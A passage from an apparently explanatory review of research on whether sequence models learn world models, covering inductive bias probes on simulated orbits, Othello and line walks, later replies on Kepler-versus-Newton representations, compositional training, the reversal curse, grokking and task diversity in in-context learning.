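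The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They depend only on whether two states are equal, so they are the same whether an Othello disc is described as black or as "mine", a choice that changed the results of linear board probes.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the study's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences (20 billion tokens) from simulated solar systems. Each sequence lists the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals of either a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and the model predicted the next bins.

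On new solar systems, the model's predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. Compared with a baseline that repeats the last position, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine the rest of the orbit. These quantities are continuous, so the researchers used a more general version of the probe. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with answers that were linear functions of the state, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. They compared the distances between the network's answers for different orbits with the corresponding distances for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The distances matched poorly. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different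 states and different answers for orbits in very similar ones.

The next test asked about force. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 1% of the force vectors along the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. An oracle that averaged the two labelled examples with the most similar true states predicted the forces well.

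They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems, plus two labelled moments from each of 1,000 test systems. The masses do not change during an orbit, so all that remained was to learn how the force varies with distance. A symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, then looked for the law behind the network's predictions. On five samples of predictions it found five different formulas, among them

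$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))\qquad\text{and}\qquad F\propto\sin\!\Big(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\Big)$$

The first does not even contain the distance. From the oracle's predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

The results show that the network's answers did not follow Newton's law. They give weaker support to Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples were random draws from one fine-tuned network's predictions on one test set, so the inputs contained no information about which sample a point would end up in. More likely, the network's predictions follow no simple formula, and a search that can combine sines, cosines and exponentials finds a different poor fit each time.

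The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and labelled two points in every orbit they tested. The match with the oracle was still poor, and the formula this time was *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ. This test addresses a possible objection that the oracle had an unfair advantage when the planet was much lighter than its sun. Such a planet follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so the network can infer very little about that mass from the positions, while the oracle receives it directly.

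A smaller version of the experiment tested three large language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt contained 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, but did not label those ten values as forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor. This tests something different from the main experiment, because a language model has been trained on text about Newton's law and has to recognise where it applies.

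### Walkers and Othello boards

The other two worlds have finitely many states, so R-IB and D-IB apply directly. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, a simple recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, Mamba, and Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, on random legal walks along a line and on Othello games. They then gave every state a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned each network on 100 labelled sequences, and repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. For comparison, they did the same with networks that started from random parameters.

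The table gives the scores for the line with five positions and for Othello. Standard errors are about 0.02 to 0.03.

| Network | Next-token training | Line R-IB | Line D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | no | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| RNN | yes | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | no | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | yes | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
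| Transformer | no | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | yes | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | no | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba | yes | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | no | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2 | yes | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

After next-token training, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time on the line and at least 99% of the time in Othello. Yet none came close to perfect scores on both measures. On the line, all the networks did well with two positions and got worse as the number grew. The transformer did consistently worse than the others, although next-token training raised its R-IB.

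Next-token training did not improve the transformer's scores in Othello. Its R-IB stayed at about 0.70 and its D-IB fell from 0.84 to 0.62. By these measures, the transformer had a weaker bias toward functions of the board after training on millions of games than it had with random parameters.

The choice of test inputs may partly explain this odd result. In most short Othello games, two sequences lead to the same board only if they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by comparing which moves each sequence contains. To prevent this, the researchers used 210 openings that all consist of the same ten moves in different orders. But the test also includes the first few moves of each opening, and those differ in which moves they contain. An untrained transformer that mostly registers which moves have occurred could therefore still tell many different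 boards apart and match many identical ones.

The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. In Othello, the pretrained transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36 with ten labelled sequences, and 0.58 and 0.85 with 500. More labels made its answers vary more, both between different states and within the same state. A single pair of scores is therefore hard to interpret, and comparisons between networks are safer when the fine-tuning is identical, as it was in the table.

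### Grouping states by their legal moves

If these networks do not extrapolate by state, they may extrapolate by the coarser next-token partition, which groups states that have the same legal moves. On the five-position line, this partition has three groups: position 1, positions 2 to 4, and position 5.

Vafa and colleagues saw a sign that models group boards by their legal moves when they fine-tuned a Mamba model, pretrained on a million Othello games, to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong, but it frequently had the same legal moves as the true board.

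To measure the effect, they split D-IB into one score for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and another for pairs with different legal moves. If a network groups states by legal moves, the first score should be lower.

| Network | Line, same moves | Line, different moves | Othello, same moves | Othello, different moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
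| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The score for states with the same moves was lower for every network in both worlds, but it was still well above zero, so the networks separate many of those states. A network that used only the next-token partition would not separate any of them. The partition therefore describes a tendency in how the networks extrapolate.

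The gap on the line could also come from distance, since positions 2, 3 and 4, which have the same legal moves, are close together. Two different positions with the same legal moves are 1.3 steps apart on average, while two with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart. A network that stored the position as a number, as the counter does, might give neighbouring positions similar answers, which would produce the same kind of gap without grouping positions by legal moves. Othello boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways too. A better test would compare pairs of states that are equally similar in other respects but differ in whether their legal moves match.

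A model that groups states by their legal moves can also track the state itself. The random-walk taxi model tends to group intersections this way (affordance packing), yet one can read nearly every intersection from its activations. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the bias Vafa and colleagues criticised can "coexist with real world modeling".

### Three new questions about Othello

Random labels are an artificial task, so Vafa and colleagues also tried three questions that someone might ask about an Othello board. These were whether there are more black or white discs (majority tiles), whether Black has more discs in the top half or the bottom half (board balance), and whether Black has more discs along the edges (edge balance). They fine-tuned every network to answer each question after every move of a game. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the untrained network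 and then for the one with next-token training.

| Network | Majority tiles | Board balance | Edge balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 75.5 → 79.2 | 80.6 → 85.6 | 81.6 → 96.4 |
| LSTM | 78.6 → 90.1 | 86.4 → 92.7 | 95.3 → 98.2 |
| Transformer | 75.4 → 95.6 | 85.5 → 96.5 | 96.7 → 99.6 |
| Mamba | 81.6 → 93.7 | 88.8 → 93.1 | 95.2 → 98.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 82.1 → 97.0 | 89.1 → 97.6 | 96.9 → 99.5 |

Next-token training helped every network on every question. It helped the transformer a great deal, cutting its error rate on majority tiles from 24.6% to 4.4%. Whatever the transformer learned from predicting moves was clearly useful for other questions about the board, even though its R-IB had not risen and its D-IB had dropped.

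This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own interpretation. Vafa and colleagues combine the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report its correlation with accuracy on the three questions as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. They conclude that models with better inductive bias scores transfer better. But the paper gives only the size of these correlations, not their sign. Calculating them from the published scores of all ten networks gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse on the new questions.

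Much of the last and largest correlation comes from one network, the untrained RNN. Its D-IB of 0.99 makes the denominator tiny and the ratio almost 23, while no other network's ratio reaches 5. It was also the least accurate network on two of the three questions and nearly the least accurate on the other. Without it, the correlations are about −0.55, −0.49 and −0.43. All three are still negative, but the last is less than half as strong as before. R-IB by itself correlates with accuracy in the expected direction, at about 0.5 to 0.8, so treating equal states alike may be the more useful half of the test. With only ten networks, none of these figures is very reliable.

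There is therefore not yet good evidence that the probe's scores predict how well a model will learn to answer new questions. The transfer results measure this more directly, and they show that next-token training on Othello gives a network a real advantage.

### Kepler or Newton

The orbit results were much worse than the Othello transfer results, possibly in part because of how the researchers set up the prediction task. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the model's failure to learn the law of gravity to three features of the original setup and try to fix each one.

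Liu and colleagues begin with the 7,000 bins. Each bin is a separate token with its own vector. These vectors start out random, so those of neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues searched the original trained network's token vectors for a direction that gives the coordinate. The best one had an R² of about 0.86, which captures the rough layout but little fine detail. A circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds of points, one for each quadrant.

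They studied the problem on a simpler dataset of sine waves, and found that the unexplained share of the map followed

$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *V* is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the unexplained share by about 2.5, and the training data would have to grow about 2.2 times to make up for it. Fewer bins give a better map but less precise positions.

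The poor map may not have caused the failure on forces. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network could store positions in a nonlinear form that their linear fit would miss. Its predictions were accurate to a small fraction of a percent, so it must have had some way to distinguish nearby bins.

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to feed the network the coordinates themselves as continuous numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than using tokens. Liu and colleagues attributed this to small errors that build up when the network continues from its own predictions, sometimes until the planet falls into the sun or flies off. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the network less sensitive to such errors. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every size of training set.

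Even then, the network did not represent forces precisely. That took a third change, which was to limit how far back it could look. In Newtonian mechanics, the current position and the one before it are enough to predict the next. For a short time step Δ*t*, approximately,

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+\mathbf a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where **a** is the acceleration that gravity causes. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A network that sees just two positions has to work out this bend, which is proportional to the force. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit has another option. Planets move in ellipses, as Johannes Kepler discovered before Newton explained why, so it can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it.

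Linear probes supported this account. The table gives approximate R² values for networks that see two or 100 past positions.

| Positions the network sees | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The change from Newton's forces to Kepler's geometry was gradual as the context grew. Predictions also became more accurate with longer context, which Liu and colleagues suggest is because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between the networks by prediction error alone would therefore pick the one that had learned Kepler's geometry over the one that computes Newton's forces. That choice is sensible for predicting orbits, because the ellipse correctly describes the world that produced the data. It fails only when someone asks about force or changes the world, for instance by adding a second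 sun.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to predict forces from a few examples. In their reply, Liu and colleagues tested whether a probe could read forces from a network's activations. They did not fine-tune their networks on a new question, so the reply does not show that the short-context network would pass the original test. Their suggestion that a Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations is speculation.

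Their world is also simpler. Every orbit has the same central mass, so the acceleration is always the same function of position, while the original networks had to allow for suns of different masses. The equation above also makes the acceleration nearly a linear combination of three positions, the network's two inputs and its output, so a linear probe may find the components of the force rather easily. The probe also read the strength of the force accurately, which is less trivial because the strength is not a linear function of those positions.

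### Whether fine-tuning hides what a model knows

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that testing a network by fine-tuning it changes the network and can destroy the structure the test is meant to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with linear probes, which leave the network's parameters fixed. On systems outside the training distribution, the probes recovered the inverse-square dependence on distance with a correlation above 0.90. With fine-tuning, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. The later layers of the fine-tuned network had discarded quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass.

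Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulated supernova, the pretrained networks predicted the next state badly and linear probes failed to recover the internal energy, yet a fully fine-tuned network estimated it with an average error of about 18%. Internò and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning taught the network the answer. In a simulation of turbulent gas, however, fine-tuning and the linear probe did about equally well (correlations of 0.81 and 0.83), so fine-tuning does not always inflate the result.

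These results make the fine-tuned model's bad force predictions weaker evidence that the pretrained model had no information about forces. Fine-tuning the orbit network on a few forces still gives bad predictions, and a probe's success shows only that the information can be read from the network.

A network can also have a good map that fine-tuning fails to use. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The network saw only the answers and code names for the cities, not their coordinates, but a recognisable world map still emerged in its activations. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the network on questions about them.

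How widely the network could use the new cities depended heavily on the kind of question it was fine-tuned on. Fine-tuning on angles let it use them in all the other tasks to a significant degree, while fine-tuning on distances let it use them only for distances. Fine-tuning on distances together with another task often gave worse results than fine-tuning on the better of the two alone. In those cases the network did not represent the new cities' locations in the same way as the old ones', and a linear probe trained on the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as when fine-tuning left out distances. When Atlantis was part of the original training data, the probe located its cities as well as any others, so their mid-ocean location did not cause the errors.

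Park concludes that a network can use one shared map to answer questions even though gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, stores new facts elsewhere. The evidence is correlational and comes from small models, but it offers another reason why a network with a sound map might do badly on an inductive bias probe, which measures the network and the fine-tuning procedure together.

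In a later orbit study, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a tokenised transformer of almost the same size as the original, again with 7,000 bins, but on only 100,000 single-planet orbits. They then fine-tuned the whole network on 25 force labels per orbit and tested it on 424 other points. Some versions were also pretrained to predict how the network's representation of a planet would change from one moment to the next. This helped some of them learn forces better, depending on how they represented positions. Some of the gains in predicting the force's direction carried over to orbits with a different shape or a heavier or lighter star. Fine-tuning can therefore reveal real differences between pretrained networks, at least when the procedure is the same for all of them.

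## Which data and training objectives make learned structure carry over

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested what training contributes by keeping small artificial worlds fixed and changing only how a model learned about them. Hiding part of each training sequence raised accuracy on certain unseen facts from under 1% to 96%.

### Hiding the intermediate states

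Each world has 1,024 states and a few actions, and every action leads from each state to some state. The actions obey the same rule in every state, such as left undoing right, but are otherwise random, so right might lead from state 17 to state 803. Detkov and Thomson held out 10% of one action's transitions, choosing only those that can be deduced from the rule and the remaining transitions. For example, if the training data include left leading from 803 to 17, then right must lead from 17 to 803.

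The models trained on paths of two actions. Suppose right leads from state 5 to state 240, and left leads back. In next-state training, the model reads "5, right, 240, left" and predicts 5. In compositional training, it reads "5, right, left" and also predicts 5, but it has to work out the middle state itself. Both kinds of training use the same paths and train the model to predict the state after every action. In the test, the model predicts only where a single held-out action leads, so it never has to chain actions.

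The table gives average accuracy on held-out transitions, in percent, for a transformer, two recurrent networks and a state-space model (a relative of Mamba).

| Rule | Next-state | Compositional |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse: one action undoes another | 0.5 | 99.4 |
| Commutative: the order of two actions does not matter | 0.7 | 99.9 |
| Composition: one action equals two others in a row | 0.1 | 88.8 |
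| Periodic: four repetitions return to the start | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Copy: two actions are identical | 100 | 100 |

A larger model did not help. Detkov and Thomson widened the transformer fivefold, increased the number of states to 8,192 and trained for up to 300,000 steps. Every next-state model learned all the seen transitions and got less than half a percent of the held-out ones right, while a compositional model of the largest size got 97%. (That size is still only ten million parameters.)

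A next-state model is always given the current state, so it can get a perfect training score by memorising the transitions it has seen. In 64% of their errors, these models gave the state that a different action leads to from the same starting state. They treated the two actions as equivalent, although the training data contradict this at almost every state.

### The linear argument

Detkov and Thomson explain the difference with a simpler model, which represents each state *s* by a vector *x*ₛ and each action *a* by a matrix *M*ₐ. The model predicts where *a* leads from *s* by computing *UM*ₐ*x*ₛ, where the matrix *U* turns the vector *M*ₐ*x*ₛ into a score for every state.

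In compositional training, the prediction after two actions *a* and *b* is *UM*_b*M*ₐ*x*ₛ. Another training path may start from *a*(*s*), the state to which *a* leads, and take *b* from there. Its prediction is *UM*_b*x*_a(s), and the correct answer is the same. The loss therefore favours parameters for which

$$M_a x_s = x_{a(s)}$$

An action's output therefore uses the same code as the model's inputs, which Detkov and Thomson call a shared state representation. Suppose this holds exactly for all transitions seen in training. If, in the training data, left leads out of *u* and right leads back, then *M*_R*M*_L*x*_u = *x*_u. About 920 states meet this condition, and their vectors have only 32 dimensions, so these vectors will generally span the whole space. If they do, *M*_R*M*_L = *I*, because only the identity matrix leaves all of them unchanged.

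Now take a held-out transition in which right leads from *s* to *t*. The model has seen left lead from *t* to *s*, so *x*ₛ = *M*_L*x*ₜ, and

$$M_R x_s = M_R M_L x_t = x_t$$

Next-state training does not guarantee that the outputs use the same code as the inputs. For any invertible matrix *G*, replacing every *M*ₐ with *GM*ₐ and *U* with *UG*⁻¹ can put the outputs in a completely different code without changing any one-step prediction or the loss. This is another case of non-identifiability.

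The argument shows which solution the compositional loss favours but does not prove that training reaches it. Trained linear models came fairly close. In the inverse world, the cosine similarity between *M*ₐ*x*ₛ and *x*_a(s) on seen transitions was 0.89 after compositional training and 0.00 after next-state training. Held-out accuracy was 93% and 0%, respectively.

The taxi and Othello transcripts also leave out the intermediate states, because they list moves but not the resulting positions. This may partly explain why some of those models learned to track positions, even though they only had to predict moves.

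### Scanned homes and family histories

Detkov and Thomson also trained transformers with 174 million parameters on views from 12 scanned homes. An agent stepped in four directions or turned by 90 degrees, and the model predicted what the agent would see next. On held-out moves that follow from the geometry, compositional models chose the right view 66% of the time, compared with 13% for next-state models. The gain varied a lot between rules. Compositional models scored 98% on a rule that relates turns to steps, but 51% on steps that undo each other.

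They then gave models goals whose shortest routes all crossed a held-out transition. Across two abstract worlds, a simulated room, and a scanned home, planning with compositional models found a shortest route 78% of the time, compared with 13% for next-state models. In the scanned home, planning with a next-state model failed on 40% of the goals, compared with 4% for a planner that used only the transitions seen in training, so the model's wrong predictions were worse than no predictions.

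To test language models, the researchers fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 with 4 to 14 billion parameters on encyclopedia-style articles about renamed people. One set of articles said, for example, that a woman's mother was Sophie, whose father was Andrew, while the other said that her mother's father was Andrew. When asked to name the maternal grandfathers of people whose grandparents had never appeared in a training question, models trained on the first wording scored 0% and models trained on the second scored 81%.

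The 81% is less impressive than it looks because the second wording already gives the answer, so the model only has to connect "mother's father" with "maternal grandfather". Removing such shortcuts in the abstract composition world cut compositional accuracy from 92% to 50%. The 0% is more surprising because the first wording puts both facts in one sentence, and the models trained on it correctly answered at least 84% of the questions about grandparents they had seen in training.

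### Loops and long chains

The failure on periodic rules persisted with paths of up to eight actions and with ten times as much training. Suppose an action leads around a loop of four states and the held-out transition is the last one, back to the start. No other transition with that action leaves the fourth state or enters the first, so the model can learn how to represent those two states only from a different action. In the standard test, the second action was random, and a shared representation for both actions would have needed at least 1,023 dimensions. When the second action did nothing, transformers recovered 99% of the held-out transitions. In the scanned homes, they also learned that four right turns cancel out, with 46% accuracy from images and 100% when numbered states replaced the images. So models can learn periodic rules from compositional training, but only if the other actions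 are compatible with those rules.

Long chains of inference are a more general problem. Detkov and Thomson define the proof depth of a held-out transition as the number of rounds of inference needed to derive it. Suppose the order of the actions F and R does not matter, and the model has seen F lead from 1 to 0, R from 0 to 2, and R from 1 to 3. F followed by R leads from 1 to 2, so R followed by F must too. Since R leads from 1 to 3, F must lead from 3 to 2, which takes one round to derive. If the model has also seen R lead from 3 to 5 and from 2 to 4, then F must lead from 5 to 4. Deriving this transition requires the first result, so its proof depth is two.

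Transformers trained on two-action paths recovered 95% of transitions at depth one, 49% at depth two, 15% at depth three and 5% at depth four, and did no better than chance at greater depths. Training on three-action paths raised accuracy at depth two by 43 percentage points. With four-action paths, accuracy on the deepest transitions levelled off at about 20%.

The models learned the transitions roughly in order of depth. With four-action paths, they reached half their final accuracy after 26,000 steps at depth one, 50,000 at depth two and 102,000 at depth three. Only 3% of their correct answers came before the answers they logically depend on, compared with 11% after shuffling the dependencies among transitions of the same depth. This suggests that training builds later inferences on earlier ones, although nobody has traced the process inside the networks. The depth results come only from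 abstract worlds with commuting actions.

### The reversal curse

In a smaller test on family relations, neither wording enabled language models to infer "Bram's child is Dana" from "Dana's parent is Bram". Detkov and Thomson attribute this to siblings, because going up to a parent and back down does not always lead to the same person. They tested this explanation with artificial family trees. With compositional training, models scored 99% when every parent had one child, 63% when each parent had a 10% chance of a second, and at most 3% when the chance was 75% or more. Adding random false facts to the one-child tree lowered scores about as much as adding siblings did.

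Siblings cannot be the whole explanation for such failures, because Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had already found them in *The Reversal Curse* with facts that identify just one person. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. When the description came before the name in training, the model supplied the correct name for 96.7% of test prompts that gave the description. When the name came first, it never did, and it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The models could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so the failures were not due to an inability to make the inference.

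*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) offered an early remedy for the reversal curse, which was to train on reversed text as well. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead added sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice." A one-billion-parameter language model then answered up to 50% of reversed questions, compared with almost none before.

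Their proof for a one-layer transformer relies on a bias of gradient descent towards weight matrices with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). A simplified version with one couple shows the idea. Let the columns stand for the person in the question and the rows for the person in the answer, with Alice first and Bob second:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & x\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The sentence saying that Alice's husband is Bob sets the lower-left entry to 1, and the two identity sentences set the diagonal entries to 1. The training sentences don't determine *x*, the link from Bob back to Alice. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 if *x* is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 if *x* is 1, so the bias towards a small nuclear norm makes *x* equal 1. Without the identity sentences, the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm has zeros everywhere except the lower left, so *x* is 0. The actual proof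 also assumes that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband", which is only roughly true of real models at best.

In another of their example sentences, the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. This is a two-step path with the middle person unnamed, as in compositional training.

A model can also learn to answer reversed questions without linking the two directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained networks from scratch on 20,000 invented facts, all but 200 of them in both directions. Networks trained on next-token prediction scored close to zero on the reverse of those 200. Networks trained to fill in hidden words, by two different methods, scored 99.5% and 100%, but accuracy fell to zero when training never hid the word that the reversed question asks for. The networks' representations of a fact and its reverse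 remained far apart, and a linear probe could not tell the step between them from the step between certain other pairs of facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as a sign that the network stores the two directions separately, though the probe could have missed a nonlinear link.

### Predicting further ahead

Other changes to the objective make a model predict more than the next token. Multi-token prediction adds a loss for several later tokens. Next-latent prediction, described earlier, uses a small extra network to predict the transformer's own final vector at the next position. After training, the transformer can generate text without the extra parts of either method.

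Teoh and colleagues compared these objectives on the random-walk taxi data. The detour column gives the percentage of trips completed when random detours were introduced at the 75% rate.

| Objective | Valid routes | Compression | Detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next-latent | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

Both additions seem to help a lot with detours on the easier trips, but on the original tests Beckmann and colleagues found almost no difference between next-token and next-latent training. Success with adversarial detours was 77.5% after next-token training and 78.5% after next-latent training, and compression was 0.52 and 0.56. Probes of the model's internal states showed the clearest gain, finding the correct next intersection for 81.9% of moves after next-token training and 94.8% after next-latent training. This makes sense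 because predicting the model's next vector requires information about where each street leads.

Zhong and colleagues tested multi-token prediction on the shortest-path taxi data. With random detours at a rate of 1%, a model trained on next-token prediction completed 69.2% of trips, and one trained to predict eight future tokens completed 71.6%. Adding losses that tie the predicted vectors to the model's actual later vectors and to the target tokens raised the completion rate to 73.3%. Vafa and colleagues' model, trained on random walks with plain next-token prediction, completed 99% of trips at the same detour rate, so the choice of training routes mattered far more than the objective. Beckmann and colleagues also conclude that data is probably the most important factor.

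Multi-token prediction has a drawback that Zhong and colleagues call structural hallucination. Suppose the training data contain only two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. A model that has to predict E two steps after A gets credit for any middle state that leads to E, including D. In a small linear model, this strengthened the learned link from A to D, a step that appears in neither path. The effect was slight in transformers trained on 100-node graphs. On one graph, the probability of legal moves fell from 99.5% to 98.5% when the model predicted four tokens instead of one, and the extra losses halved that drop.

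The benefits also depend on the task. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. On targets left out of training, Teoh and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 33% with next-token training to 57% with multi-token prediction and 59% with next-latent prediction. But for language models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on standard benchmarks rose only from 58.8% to 59.2% with next-latent prediction and did not rise with multi-token prediction.

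### Training long after the data fit

Detkov and Thomson's compositional transformers learned every seen transition of the inverse world within 1,200 steps, but took 16,000 to get half of the held-out ones right. This kind of delay, where accuracy on new questions rises long after the model has fitted its training data, is called grokking.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer could learn to combine facts, using invented facts like "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The training set contained all the single facts and many two-step conclusions, such as the year Barack's wife was born, but these conclusions used only 95% of the facts. After 14,000 steps, the network had fitted the training set but still got more than 90% of new conclusions from the same facts wrong. After about 50 times as many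 steps, it got almost all of them right. But its accuracy on conclusions from the other 5% of facts stayed at zero, even after two million steps.

They explain the delay by proposing that the general method takes longer to learn but needs less storage. With 40,000 single facts and nine conclusions for each fact in the 95%, a network that memorises everything stores about 382,000 items. A network that looks up the two steps in turn needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training, favours the solution that stores less.

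The two copies also explain the failure on the other facts. The network looks up the first step in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. A fact that is never used as a second step in training isn't copied to the upper layers, so the network cannot find it there. When comparing two people's ages, however, the network can look up both ages in parallel in the lower layers. On comparisons, the trained network did generalise to facts it had seen only individually.

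Two studies from 2026 overcame the limit on two-step conclusions. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues passed each input through the same four layers several times, so that a fact stored once was available at every step. These networks first memorised the training set, then learned to draw new conclusions from familiar combinations of facts, and finally learned to combine facts they had seen only individually. Ordinary transformers with four or eight layers never reached the last stage. Extra passes at test time also let the looped networks follow longer chains than those in training, but too many passes made the answers worse.

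Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the ordinary architecture and changed only the data. They added a second version of each individual fact, in which a placeholder token moved the fact to the position of the second step. The network then learned to combine facts it had seen only individually, with complete success in a world of 200 entities. The method failed when the facts already seen in combination were not also given in the new format, and when there were no two-step examples. In a larger world, reformatting only some of the facts never seen in combination was not enough.

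None of this requires long training. Wang and colleagues found that with 18 conclusions per fact, accuracy on new conclusions reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that grokking and the formation of the general circuit can each happen without the other. All these results come from networks trained from scratch on invented facts, whereas large language models are trained on far messier data.

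### The number and range of training tasks

A model may also need to see many tasks before it can solve new ones. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) tested this with linear functions. Each prompt gives examples of one function's inputs and outputs, and the transformer predicts the next output. With up to about 64 functions in the training set, the transformer behaved as if no others existed and could not solve new ones. Small transformers stopped behaving this way at about 2^11.5, or 2,900, functions, and above that number they learned much as if the supply of functions were unlimited. The total number of training sequences was the same throughout, so the greater variety of functions caused the change.

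A predictor with the lowest possible loss on 2,900 training functions would base its predictions only on those functions, even when given new ones. The transformer solved new problems because it did not reach that loss, so a closer fit to the training distribution would have made it worse at them.

Later work found the same shift in other settings and tested which kinds of variety matter. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that more diverse tasks consistently moved transformers from memorising to generalising, both in regression and in tasks such as drawing balls from urns. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied the range of the tasks instead of their number. Each task was a direction in space, and training covered only the directions within a certain angle. Once that angle reached about 120 degrees, the transformers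 could also solve tasks in the directions left out, and making the network deeper did not change this threshold. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves for a simplified model that diverse tasks can enable generalisation to regions with zero probability in training, and finds similar behaviour in GPT-2-style transformers. However, the new tasks in the regression experiments were all linear functions, like the training tasks, so the results do not show whether a wide range of one kind of task helps with another kind.

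## Large language models on altered versions of familiar tasks

Large language models learn from a far wider range of tasks than the small networks in the regression experiments. Outsiders rarely know which tasks these are, so researchers usually test generalisation indirectly, by changing one detail of a task that a model does well and comparing the scores. A model with a general method should score almost as well on the altered task, while one that depends on familiar examples should score much worse.

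Comparing scores on the familiar and altered versions works only if nothing else about the task changes, which is hard to arrange. The altered version may be harder, for instance because it needs an extra step. Its wording may be ambiguous, so that a sensible reader could answer a different question. Original test items may have leaked into the training data, which raises the score on the familiar version. A correct answer may also exceed the model's output limit.

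### Arithmetic in base 9

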